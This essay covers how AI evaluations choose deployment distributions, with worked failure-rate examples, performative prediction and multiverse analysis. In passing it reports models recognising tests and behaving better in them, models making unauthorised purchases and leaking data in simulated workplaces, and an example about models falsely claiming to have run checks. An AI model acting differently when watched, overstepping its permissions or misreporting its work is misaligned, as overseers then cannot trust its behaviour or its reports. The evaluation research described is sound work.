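# Testing AI evaluation conclusions against several candidate deployment distributions

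## What a deployment distribution is and why evaluations need one

Companies that build AI models, government institutes and independent research groups test models before release, mostly to learn how they will behave after release. They may want to know, for example, how often a new chat assistant will give users harmful advice. No test can measure that directly, because the use has not happened yet. The evaluator instead runs the model on a collection of inputs, counts the failures, and uses that count to estimate how often the model will fail on the different and far larger collection of inputs that real users will supply.

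Some share of the conversations in that larger collection will concern medication, and another share computer code. Some will be in Hindi, have a web-search tool switched on, or include a company's standing instructions to the model. The *deployment distribution* is how often each kind of input and condition occurs when a model is in use. The *test distribution* is the set of inputs and conditions from which an evaluation draws its items. A *deployment context* is a single setting of use, with its own users, tasks, product, instructions, tools and time period. One model usually serves several contexts.

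To say how often a system fails, an evaluation must specify the set of cases over which failures are counted. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about automated driving, where public crash reports give the number of crashes but not the miles driven. A company whose cars drive more miles, or harder ones, has more chances to crash, so crash counts alone cannot rank it against a rival. The paper treats the deployment distribution as part of a claim, rather than a qualification added afterwards, because it defines the population the claim is about.

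### Failure rates under two distributions

Call the test distribution Q and the deployment distribution P. For any input x (conditions included), let h(x) be the probability that the model fails on it. The failure rate under Q is the chance of a failure on an input picked at random in the way the test picks them. The failure rate under P is the same chance for an input picked at random from real use. In symbols:

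R(Q) = average of h(x) when x comes from Q

R(P) = average of h(x) when x comes from P

It is often easier to sort inputs into kinds. If kind k makes up a share qₖ of the test and a share pₖ of real use, and the model fails on a fraction rₖ of inputs of that kind, then

R(Q) = Σₖ qₖ rₖ and R(P) = Σₖ pₖ rₖ

The two sums contain the same failure rates and differ only in the weights. Using the same rates in both assumes that the model behaves the same way on a given kind of input whether or not it is being tested. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), a statistical paper on checking predictive models before they go into use, calls the quantity corresponding to R(P) "target risk". If a model's errors are concentrated where deployment inputs are common, its target risk can be much worse than its test error.

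The gap between the two rates can be very large. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, gives harassment results for one model on two sets of inputs. On difficult conversations, which OpenAI chose because its existing models were handling them badly, 17.8% of outputs failed. On conversations broadly like recent ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of turns would violate the harassment policy. The first rate is over 300 times the second, though the comparison is rough because the graders and the units of counting may differ. OpenAI uses the difficult set to track progress on hard cases and warns that error rates on it do not represent average traffic.

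### Why a clean test does not bound failures in use

In that example, the test was harsher than deployment. A test that is milder than deployment is more worrying, and this can happen even when the test produces no failures.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the simplest form of the argument. Suppose a model fails on every input in some region A and nowhere else. Then R(Q) is the share of test inputs that fall in A, and R(P) is the share of real inputs that do. Nothing in the definitions of the two distributions links these shares, so R(Q) can be arbitrarily close to zero while R(P) is close to one. A run of tests on draws from Q with no failures therefore puts an upper bound on R(Q), but it can bound R(P) only if the evaluator adds an assumption linking P to Q.

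A small case shows the size of the problem. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, describes a self-driving car whose test set contains hardly any snow, and a buyer who lives where it snows on nearly every trip. Put some invented numbers on it. The car fails on every snowy trip and on no other; snow makes up 1 in 1,000 test trips and 9 in 10 of the buyer's. Then:

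R(Q) = 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.1%

R(P) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 90%

Suppose the evaluator runs 520 independent test trips, the same as the number of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The chance that none of them is snowy, so that the car passes every test, is 0.999 to the power 520, or about 59%. Kaur calculates that zero failures in 520 trials would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.57%. That conclusion is correct for Q, where the true rate is 0.1%, but the buyer's failure rate is 90%.

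Better statistical methods would not solve this problem. Srivastava considers two models that behave identically except on the rare inputs, where one is safe and the other is not. An evaluator who draws none of those inputs cannot tell which model is being tested, so any estimate of R(P) must be badly off for at least one of them. The resulting lower limit on the expected error is (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ, where ε and δ are the shares of the dangerous inputs in testing and in use, L is the difference in average loss between those inputs and all others, and m is the number of draws. With the numbers above, the limit is about 13 percentage points. More draws reduce it, but if Q contains no snow, ε is zero and no number of draws helps.

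One possible linking assumption is that no input is more than c times as common in use as it is in the test. If that holds, R(P) is at most c times R(Q). With c equal to 2, the clean run of 520 trips would cap the failure rate in use at 1.14%, which is useful. In the snow case, c is 900 and the cap is above 100%, so it doesn't limit the failure rate at all. However, nobody can put a number on c without making some claim about P.

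Evaluators also cannot safely assume that c is small. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts had a textual similarity of about 0.18 to one another and under 0.06 to the real queries. Because the real queries were ordinary ones, the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble requests from people who mean harm, which are the requests they are meant to imitate.

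### Three uses of a reference distribution

Evaluators therefore have to say something about P, but they almost never have P itself. They have last month's logs, a public dataset, or a guess about who the customers will be. The *reference distribution*, D, is the sample or weighting that an evaluator uses to represent deployment. The evaluator can calculate only R(D). Evaluators use a reference distribution for three purposes, and they don't always state that they are using one.

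The most obvious use of a deployment distribution is to forecast failure rates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. They take real conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then labels the replies for each kind of misbehaviour. They write the resulting rate as r(X → Y), where X is the new model and Y is the old model from which the conversations came. In the terms above, the conversations with Y are D, and R(D) is the forecast of R(P). Once the new model is released, they can check the forecast by running the same grader on its real traffic. Most of the experiments used ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the use of their data, and excluded business traffic, API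 traffic and conversations with file attachments. Williams and colleagues therefore say that the forecasts are conditional on the traffic sampled.

OpenAI made the same distinction more sharply a few months later. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It describes the result as a signal about risk from internal use rather than a direct measure of safety outside the company, because the same model has a different distribution P in each setting.

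Any score that averages over several benchmarks involves the same kind of choice, because its weights reflect a judgment about how much each kind of task matters. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, tested seven models on science questions, two levels of mathematics and a truthfulness test. They combined the four results into one weighted score and analysed how sensitive the comparison is to the weights.

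Most benchmark averages weight all task types equally, so they implicitly assume a deployment in which each type turns up equally often. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) points out that this need not match any actual deployment. The study compares four routers, which are programs that decide which model should handle a request. It recalculates their success rates under five mixtures of traffic and finds that which router leads can depend on the mixture.

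*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a theoretical version of the same complaint. In its model, an AI system is reliable at scattered points and uncertain in the gaps between them, especially the wide ones. Users land in wide gaps more often than in narrow ones, but a benchmark that weights every gap equally doesn't account for this. In the baseline case, the average uncertainty users encounter is twice the benchmark's figure. The factor of two depends on how the model distributes the gaps, but the benchmark understates uncertainty whenever the gaps differ in width.

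The remaining job is to judge whether a test looks like real use, which matters because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, and then the failure rates rₖ differ between Q and P. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measure how realistic audits look with a "realism win rate". They show a model two transcripts, one from a simulated safety audit and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the audit. If the model could not tell them apart, the rate would be about 50%. With standard audits it was 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2% for Claude Opus 4.8.

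Judging whether an audit is realistic also requires a sample to represent real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues used two separate samples, one of 20 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and one of 20 sessions in which researchers worked with the coding agent Claude Code. "Realistic" here means more like real use than the 20 transcripts in the sample, so an audit might do well against one sample and badly against the other.

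Williams and colleagues used a far larger reference, OpenAI's own production traffic. A detector labelled between 98.9% and 100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. Many of the mislabelled conversations came from users testing the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. Real use contains a fair amount of material that looks like an exam, and the amount depends on which users are sampled.

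### Four kinds of conclusion

A *conclusion* is the claim an evaluator draws from the scores. Conclusions come in four kinds, and changing the reference distribution can overturn one kind without affecting another.

A *level* is a claim about the size of a rate. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with the model GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the harassment policy. Levels are the kind of claim most sensitive to the deployment distribution, since almost any change in its weights changes them.

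A *threshold* conclusion is a claim that a rate is above or below a given value. For example, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. If the true rate is far below the threshold, the estimate can be off by a large factor without changing the conclusion. But a small shift in traffic can reverse the conclusion when the true rate is close to the threshold.

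An *order* is a ranking of models. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports tests in simulated workplaces with deliberately ambiguous instructions. GPT-6 Astra produced misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data, in 3.4% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 18.8%. OpenAI ran the tests again with an added instruction, the default for users, that tells the model when to ask the user for approval. The rates fell to 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol, so Astra stayed ahead, though by much less. But two of the older models changed places. GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly worse than Sol without the instruction (19.7% against 18.8%) and slightly better with it (7.2% against 8.0%). Gaps that small may well be noise, but the only change between the two runs was one condition of use.

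The last kind is a *direction*, the claim that a rate will rise or fall when a new model replaces an old one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that disallowed responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, and that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. Both forecasts compare one simulation with another. Subtracting the levels in successive system cards would be a poor substitute. The harassment rate was 56 per 100,000 turns in the GPT-5.5 card and 8.6 in the next one, but OpenAI changed its simulation so much between the two cards that it does not treat the earlier estimates as comparable.

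All of these conclusions rest on some D, and in most cases another D would have been defensible too. The GPT-5.6 forecasts use ChatGPT conversations with the previous model and leave out any that contain images. An evaluator concerned with business customers might have wanted their traffic instead, and one who expected new uses might have distrusted old conversations. Each defensible choice of D is a *candidate distribution*, and the *candidate set* is all the candidate distributions under which someone tests a conclusion. A conclusion *survives* if it holds under every distribution in the stated set, allowing for sampling error. An evaluator can therefore ask of any published level, threshold, order or direction what follows if the reference distribution could reasonably have been different.

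## Why the choice of deployment distribution is an operationalisation

An *operationalisation* is a measurable specification chosen to stand for a broader concept. For example, "household income below 60% of the national median" is one operationalisation of poverty. A researcher who used wealth or food spending instead would count somewhat different households as poor, without being wrong. The reference distribution in an AI evaluation is likewise an operationalisation of "deployment".

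The political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, explain how such choices arise by separating four levels. A background concept is the range of meanings people attach to a word such as "democracy". A systematised concept is the explicit definition a particular researcher adopts. Indicators are the procedures for scoring cases under that definition, and scores are the results. Adcock and Collier use "operationalisation" only for the step from definition to indicators.

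Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply a version of this scheme to generative AI. They argue that AI researchers often jump straight from the background concept to a measuring instrument, which makes it unclear exactly what the instrument measures. They focus mainly on the concept being measured, such as stereotyping. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, extend the scheme to the population in which an evaluator measures that concept. They hold that a population also needs a definition and then a procedure, and they call the sampling design the "operationalized population". The reference distribution belongs at this operationalisation step.

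### From the word "deployment" to a dataset

Before a company releases a general chat assistant, an evaluator might want to know how often it will give harmful medical advice in deployment. At first, "deployment" covers everything anyone will do with the model, including conversations in the company's app, requests from software that other businesses build on the model, work by the company's own staff, and attempts at misuse.

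The evaluator has to define the deployment distribution, for example as "all replies to adults in the company's own app during the first three months after release, with each reply counting once". This definition fixes the product, the people, the period and the unit of counting, and the evaluator could have chosen any of them differently. Wallach and colleagues discuss a similar choice in measuring how much demeaning text a system produces. An evaluator who wants to learn what a typical user is likely to see would take outputs from typical use as the population, while one who wants to develop tools that reduce such text might take outputs from adversarial use.

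The evaluator next needs a sampling rule. No replies from the first three months after release exist yet, so the rule has to draw on other data. It might be "10,000 conversations drawn at random from last month's English-language traffic with the previous model". This rule substitutes the previous model for the new one, a past month for a future quarter, and English for all languages. A bad substitution can ruin the estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that an evaluator who samples from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, is likely to vastly overestimate how common stereotyping is in typical use.

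The last step, from rule to dataset, depends on decisions that other people made earlier. Lin and colleagues point out that operational records reflect choices about which events to log, how to define them and how to handle missing information.

Accurate records can still mislead if the rule for selecting them is poor. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes how Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, measured a claimant's monthly income. The system added up wages over a rolling one-month period that began when the person submitted a claim. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in a month and lose benefit as a result. Both payments were correctly recorded, but the error came from where the month began.

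The choice of deployment distribution still has limits. Adcock and Collier contrast "triangle", which everyone defines the same way, with "democracy", which scholars define in competing ways. They say scholars have a real choice of how to define democracy, but a field's shared understanding rules out eccentric definitions. They advise researchers to justify a definition by their research goals rather than insist that the word itself excludes the alternatives. "Deployment" is closer to "democracy" than to "triangle". For a general assistant, it could reasonably mean last month's app traffic or next year's business traffic, but not a set of school chemistry questions.

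### The argument for several defensible distributions

The case for treating the reference distribution as a choice rests on four premises:

1. A claim about deployment concerns future use.
2. Future use depends on things that are still unsettled when the evaluator runs the test, and one of them is the effect of the model itself.
3. Even a fixed body of use yields different distributions, depending on what the evaluator counts.
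4. The decision that the evaluation serves narrows the options, but often leaves more than one.

If all four hold, the available data cannot determine a single deployment distribution, so the evaluator has to choose one on other grounds.

Predicting future use from past records requires an assumption about how the two are related. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains the difficulty with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits both the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that emeralds are green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Choosing between them requires something beyond the observations. The same problem arises with usage logs. Suppose that coding made up 20% of an assistant's traffic in June, 22% in July and 24% in August. The share could level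 off at 24%, or it could keep rising by two points a month and reach 36% in February. A larger sample from the same three months would not help to choose between these hypotheses.

**The effect of the model.** Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictive models that change what they predict. In their example, a bank's model estimates that an applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely. Each model therefore brings about its own distribution of cases. Write P(m) for the distribution that model m brings about, and R(m, P) for the failure rate of m on distribution P. Their framework then separates two quantities:

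R(m, P(m)), the failure rate of a model on the use that it brings about itself

R(m, P(m′)), the failure rate of a model on the use that a different model, m′, brought about

"Performative Prediction" calls a model's expected loss on the data distribution that its own deployment produces "performative risk", and its expected loss on the distribution that another model's deployment produces "decoupled performative risk". Before a release, an evaluator wants to know the new model's performative risk but has traffic only from earlier models, which can be used to estimate the decoupled risk. OpenAI's forecasts are estimates of decoupled risk because they use conversations with its previous model.

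Suppose a new assistant fails on 1% of ordinary questions and 6% of long coding tasks. Coding made up 10% of traffic with the old assistant, so the decoupled rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%. The new assistant is much better at coding, and as people notice this, coding grows to 40% of traffic. The failure rate in use is then 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3%, twice the forecast, even though the evaluator measured the failure rate on each kind of task perfectly.

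Perdomo and colleagues' proofs about retraining assume that a small change in the model can shift the distribution only slightly, within a limit set by a number ε. Someone who relies on the old model's traffic makes a similar assumption, and needs some reason to think the effect is small. The examples Perdomo and colleagues give include credit, road traffic and crime prediction. Their theory explains how use can depend on the model, but it doesn't estimate how strongly the use of chat assistants does.

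The model is also only one of several influences on the deployment distribution. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model produces the same distribution every time it is deployed. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) drops that assumption and combines the model's effect with outside influences such as seasons, policy changes and market forces. A weight between 0 and 1, which can vary over time, sets their relative strength. A price cut or a new file-upload button could also change who uses a chat assistant and for what, and the company may not have decided on either when the evaluator runs the test.

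Feedback also occurs within a single conversation, because what a user types next depends on what the system has just written. Wallach and colleagues therefore warn against simply feeding a new system the inputs users gave to another. They suggest simulating users, but say the simulation would need careful validation. OpenAI's method reduces the problem by having the new model write only the next reply, though everything before that reply still comes from a conversation with the old model.

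**The unit of counting.** Lin and colleagues say of crash statistics that the denominator defines the question, and the same is true of chat traffic. Imagine an assistant with 100 users. Ninety of them each have one casual conversation of four messages, lasting five minutes. The other ten are programmers, and each has ten coding conversations of 30 messages, lasting an hour. The model fails on 0.2% of casual messages and 1% of coding messages. The overall failure rate depends on how the evaluator weights this traffic:

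| What counts equally | Coding's share of the total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each user | 10% | 0.28% |
| Each conversation | 53% | 0.62% |
| Each message | 89% | 0.91% |
| Each hour of use | 93% | 0.94% |

All four rows describe the same events. A company that has promised to keep failures below 0.5% has kept its promise only if the evaluator counts by user.

An evaluator must also decide what counts as an input. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) describes an experiment with image generators in which some versions silently rewrote participants' prompts before producing the picture. With such a product, the prompts people write are distributed differently from those the image model receives, and an evaluator could reasonably sample from either distribution.

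Much of the choice of deployment distribution becomes easier once the purpose of the evaluation is clear. A hospital choosing an assistant for its doctors can ignore what teenagers ask it. A team that reviews flagged messages will probably want to count messages, since each one takes up staff time, while a regulator who thinks every member of the public matters equally has a reason to count users. But the regulator's purpose does not settle which period to use, or whether the population should include businesses that may adopt the model next year.

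### The reference class problem

*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) discusses a related difficulty in the philosophy of probability. A single case belongs to many groups, and its probability seems to depend on which group one uses. Suppose a nurse asks an assistant, in Portuguese, about the dose of a drug for a child. In tests, the assistant fails on 2% of medical questions and 0.5% of questions in Portuguese, and there are too few Portuguese questions about children's doses to calculate a separate rate. Both figures are correct for their groups, but neither is plainly the probability that this nurse will get a bad answer.

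Evaluations of deployment mostly avoid this version of the problem because they measure how often a model fails across a whole population of uses. Once someone has defined the population, that average exists whether or not any single conversation has a probability of its own. But a similar problem arises in forecasting a particular model's traffic, because its launch is also a one-off event. An evaluator could group the launch with the company's previous launch, with other launches that came with a price cut, or with rival products in the same market, and each grouping may suggest a different mix of uses.

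The problem is less serious for predictions about individuals when there are many of them. Suppose two statistical models predict the chance of readmission for thousands of hospital patients, and their predictions differ by more than ε for at least a fraction ε of patients. Those patients fall into two groups, depending on which model gives the higher figure, and at least one group contains a fraction ε/2 or more of all patients. Within that group the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so at least one average must be wrong by more than ε/2. Outcomes from enough such patients show which model is wrong, and a statistician can correct it. Every correction reduces the model's squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so after a limited number of rounds the two models agree closely about nearly everyone.

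This reassurance does not extend to the choice between candidate deployment distributions, because the procedure needs outcomes sampled from the population in question, and each candidate defines that population differently. Before a launch, there are no outcomes from use of the new model. Afterwards, an evaluator can use real traffic to reject a candidate that put coding at 10% if the true share is 40%, but cannot use it to decide whether to weight by user or by message.

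### Open-ended use and invented distributions

Writing down a probability for every possible input is mathematically easy, but Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) explain in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that it achieves little for open-ended interaction with a language model, because specifying a distribution does not establish that future conversations will follow it. The history of a conversation cannot by itself identify the process that produces the user's next message, which may depend on the user's choices, the model's responses, the design of the interface and the workflow around it. An evaluator therefore still has to say which population or process the test represents and why it suits the intended use. They conclude that benchmark averages cannot be defended as guarantees for that use if nobody can justify those assumptions.

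Mukundan and colleagues' argument is about who has to justify what. It includes no experiment and doesn't show that any particular forecast is wrong. A company whose past forecasts were roughly accurate has some evidence for its method, even without a theory of how users behave. Where no single distribution is defensible, Mukundan and colleagues say, testing scenarios and analysing plausible environments can support narrower claims.

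### The objection from full logs

A company that records every conversation has almost no need to choose a deployment distribution when describing past use, because it can look the distribution up. Full logs remove sampling error for the traffic they cover, and they rule out many candidates that an outsider might consider. For example, if the logs show that 20% of past messages concerned code, the company can reject a guess that the figure was 2%.

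Good records also allow comparisons that would otherwise be impossible. Lin and colleagues cite an analysis of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's automated cars. The analysts could compare crashes per mile with figures for human drivers because they had the company's mileage, which a public database of crashes does not provide. But they still had to choose which human driving to compare with, and how valid the result is depends on how well the places, operating conditions and road types match.

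An AI company with full logs still has the same kind of work to do. It must choose the unit of counting, and its evaluation may use only part of the logs, as when OpenAI leaves business traffic out of a forecast. The logs also come from models that users already have. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a repeating cycle in which developers optimise a model and the distribution then shifts in response to its deployment, so the logs always lag one step behind the model under evaluation. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) identifies this as an important challenge for anyone who uses historical data to predict outcomes under future models. The objection succeeds when the new model barely changes how people use the product and the company only wants to know about its own customers.

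### The objection that every measurement involves choices

A sceptic might accept all of this and find it trivial. Jacobs and Wallach themselves show that even measuring a person's height takes assumptions, such as whether hair and shoes count. For a wheelchair user, sitting height may be more relevant than standing height. If height is an operationalisation too, calling the choice of deployment distribution one does not identify anything wrong with AI evaluations in particular.

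That is correct, and the label is not meant as a criticism. The choice matters when the alternatives change the answer. Shoes add a few centimetres but seldom change which of two people is taller. In the table above, switching from users to messages more than triples the failure rate and raises it above the 0.5% limit. An evaluator can find out whether the choice matters by checking whether the conclusion holds under the other candidate distributions.

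### Sampling error and distribution shift

Published evaluations often give a margin of error. It covers only sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from which cases the evaluator happened to draw, though readers can easily mistake it for the total uncertainty. Like the bound from the clean run of 520 test trips, it applies only to the distribution that supplied the cases.

Economists face a similar difficulty with official statistics. Manski (2015), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics*, notes that statisticians can measure sampling error by established principles, and that the challenge is to measure other kinds of error. One of these is "conceptual uncertainty", which concerns how to interpret a figure rather than how large it is. In a VoxEU column, Manski traces it to unclear concepts or to an incomplete understanding of the information a statistic provides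 about them. Doubt about which distribution should represent deployment is partly conceptual uncertainty.

*Distribution shift* also differs from the choice of deployment distribution, because it is a change in how people actually use the system. If users ask more tax questions in April than in January, the distribution has shifted, and an evaluator with a settled definition of deployment can account for this by collecting newer data. Shift does not explain the differences between the four failure rates in the table, which all came from the same unchanged body of traffic. In forecasting, however, uncertainty about how use will shift is one reason to consider several candidate distributions.

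### When one distribution is enough

Some products leave so little choice of deployment distribution that a single reference distribution is enough. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a defensible model of inputs may be possible for a "bounded workflow". They say regulators should require explicit boundaries covering tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, and monitoring for changes.

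In a hypothetical case, an insurance company uses a language model to sort incoming letters among twelve departments and wants to know whether a newer model would misdirect fewer of them. The mix of letters has hardly changed in years. The senders do not know that a model reads their letters, so a better model will not change what they send. The letter is the natural unit to count, and the decision concerns only this mailroom. A random sample of last year's letters, spread over all twelve months to cover seasonal changes, can represent deployment, and the main remaining uncertainty is sampling error.

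Whether a single distribution is justified depends as much on the decision as on the product. If the model's developer used the same result to tell other insurers that the new model sorts letters better, the claim would cover mailrooms with other customers, languages and departments. Last year's letters from one company would then be only one of several candidate distributions.

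## Choosing which candidate distributions to test

When several reference distributions are defensible, an evaluator can test a conclusion under each of them, but a careless or biased list of candidates will give a misleading answer. Social scientists have worked on a similar problem in data analysis for about a decade, and much of what they learned also applies to deployment distributions.

### Multiverse analysis

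In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed a *multiverse analysis*, which repeats a study's analysis under every reasonable combination of choices for preparing the data. Their example was two studies, with 275 and 502 women, that had reported that fertility affects religious and political attitudes differently in single women and in women in relationships. The original researchers had to decide, for instance, which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether a woman "dating or involved with only one partner" is single.

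Steegen and colleagues listed five such choices, with two to five options each. These gave 180 combinations for the first study and 270 for the second. In each study, 60 combinations were inconsistent because they used one measure of cycle length to exclude women and another to date their next period, which left 120 and 210. The original analysis of religiosity in the first study had found a statistically significant effect, but only 7 of the 120 combinations did. The result for social attitudes in the second study depended largely on how the women in the ambiguous group were classified. The effect was nearly always significant if they counted as single, but not if they counted as being in a relationship. A clearer question about relationships would have removed that choice and two thirds of the combinations.

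Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) brought the method into machine learning in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*. They re-examined a disputed claim that one way of training neural networks works better than another, and found that which one did better depended almost entirely on the learning rate, the size of the steps taken in training. In a second case they also varied the dataset, which is closer to varying a deployment distribution. A pattern linking learning rate, batch size and accuracy held on two image datasets, but they could not train any model successfully on a third.

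To compare candidate deployment distributions, an evaluator can keep the model fixed and change the reference distribution. The scoring rule should stay fixed too. Kaur points out that a measured harm rate depends on the scoring rule, the method of provoking failures and the assumed attacker as well as on the model, so changing several of these at once makes a difference hard to explain. Evaluators can vary the scoring separately, as *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) does by changing the language model that judges answers in the Arena-Hard benchmark.

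Deployment choices don't combine as freely as the choices in a data analysis. Three options for each of eight deployment features would give 6,561 combinations, but most, such as a free chat app whose users can edit the company's internal code, wouldn't match any real product. It makes more sense to describe a few complete deployment contexts than to test every combination.

### A procedure for specifying candidates

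The evaluator can build the candidate set in six steps:

1. State the decision that the evaluation will inform, and the exact claim.
2. List the deployment contexts that the claim covers.
3. Describe each context with the same fields: users, tasks, languages, system instructions, tools, conversation length, period and unit of counting.
4. Write down why each candidate is defensible, and why any rejected candidate is not.
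5. Separate candidates that test the same claim from those that answer another question.
6. Fix the set before seeing results.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" for data from deployed systems, which sets out the assumptions needed to treat operational records as evidence for a claim. Automated driving already has a standard way to describe a context, the "operational design domain", which specifies the places, weather, roads and traffic in which a car is meant to drive itself. A claim about conditions outside that domain needs more evidence.

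The fields in step 3 serve the same purpose for an AI assistant. System instructions (the standing text that a company or developer gives the model before the user writes anything) and tools each need their own field. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports a test in which the same scaffold, the software and instructions around a model, raised one model's score on one measure to the maximum and left another model's score unchanged. An evaluator therefore can't test the models without the scaffold and add the same correction to each score.

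### A general assistant in four contexts

Suppose a company wants to replace its current model with a new one in all its products on the same day. It is worried about false reports of work, such as the model saying that it ran a test or checked a source when it did not. Its claim is that the new model will do this less often than the old one in every setting where the company deploys it. The evaluator fills in the fields like this:

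| Field | Consumer chat | Developer interface | Workplace assistant | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Adults with free or paid accounts | Customers of other firms' software | Staff of firms that buy licences | The company's engineers and researchers |
| Tasks | Advice, study, writing, web searches | Customer service, sorting documents, code | Email, meeting notes, spreadsheets | Long coding tasks, running experiments |
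| Languages | All supported languages | Those of the developers' markets | Those of the firms' offices | English |
| System instructions | The company's standard text | Written by each developer | Standard text plus each firm's rules | Short project notes |
| Tools | Web search, image upload | Whatever the developer connects, often nothing | Mail, calendar, shared files | Terminal, code repositories |
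| Conversation length | About three replies | Usually one reply | About five replies, with long documents | Hundreds of steps |
| Period | Three months, including exam season | The latest month, because customers change fast | A full quarter, including end-of-quarter reports | The two weeks since the internal tools last changed |
| Unit of counting | Each reply | Each request | Each finished task | Each finished task |
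| Why it is defensible | The largest group of people meet the model here | Other firms' products will depend on it | Firms act on its reports of finished work | A false report could spoil the company's own research |

The claim covers every setting, so a single column in which the new model does worse refutes it. The developer column is the hardest to fill in because the company can see the instructions its current customers have written, but not those that future customers will write. The evaluator might therefore split the column into two candidate distributions, one based on existing customers and one on the kinds of firm likely to sign up next.

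If the company claimed only that false reports would become rarer overall, no single column would be enough to test that claim. The candidates would be mixtures of all four contexts, with shares taken from usage records or forecasts. Each mixture would need to use the same unit for all its shares, because the choice of unit affects their size.

### Finding contexts that no log contains

A company's logs can supply most of the consumer column, but they contain nothing about a product nobody has used yet. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes how an organisation considering an AI system can learn about the setting from the people in it. The organisation gathers those who will decide on the system, use it, answer for it or be affected by it. The team uses interviews, workshops, surveys and documents to learn how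 the work is done and what people worry about. It then writes a "Context Brief" covering the people involved, their decision points and constraints, how the system might affect outcomes, and what remains unknown.

A language model can help by summarising policies and records, but Holmes and colleagues say that informal workarounds, incentives and time pressure usually come out only in conversation with the people concerned.

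In their hypothetical example, a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees wants to hire Rail Operations Controllers across 20 regions, using a purchased tool that ranks applicants and a chatbot that answers questions about them. According to the brief, recruiters have many applications and little time, and are starting to trust the top-ranked names by default. They use the chatbot for borderline or surprising applicants, and during hiring meetings. Nobody knows how often they overrule the ranking or whether anyone records it.

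An evaluator could build a candidate distribution from that brief. If recruiters mainly ask the chatbot about borderline applicants, a sample weighted towards those applicants would represent use better than a random sample, in which most applicants might be clear acceptances or rejections. The vendor's logs from other customers might not show this pattern, since those customers may work differently.

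Holmes and colleagues designed the process mainly to decide what to measure, such as over-reliance or fairness, so using it to list contexts extends their idea. They have not yet tried it in a real deployment, and they warn that many organisations have incomplete documents or lack the skills to run it well. It is a sensible way to find missing candidates, but there is no evidence yet about how many it finds.

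### Which candidates belong together

Listing contexts widely will produce some candidates that do not belong in the set. In *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) consider an analysis defensible if a researcher could justify it to peer reviewers as the only one in the study. Similarly, a candidate deployment distribution is defensible if an evaluator could justify it as the only reference distribution for its context. The test applies to the whole description, because entries that are reasonable individually can be unreasonable together. For example, hundreds of steps is a sensible length for an internal coding task, and "usually no tools" is a sensible entry for the developer interface, but hardly anyone runs hundreds of steps without tools.

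Two candidates can pass this test and still not belong in the same set. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, argue that researchers often treat options as interchangeable when they aren't. They sort decisions into three types. In a Type E decision, the options are equivalent, so picking one over another is arbitrary. In a Type N decision, they are not, because one option is a worse measure, gives a less precise estimate or answers a different question. In a Type U decision, the researcher doesn't know whether the options are equivalent, or knows that they differ but not which is right.

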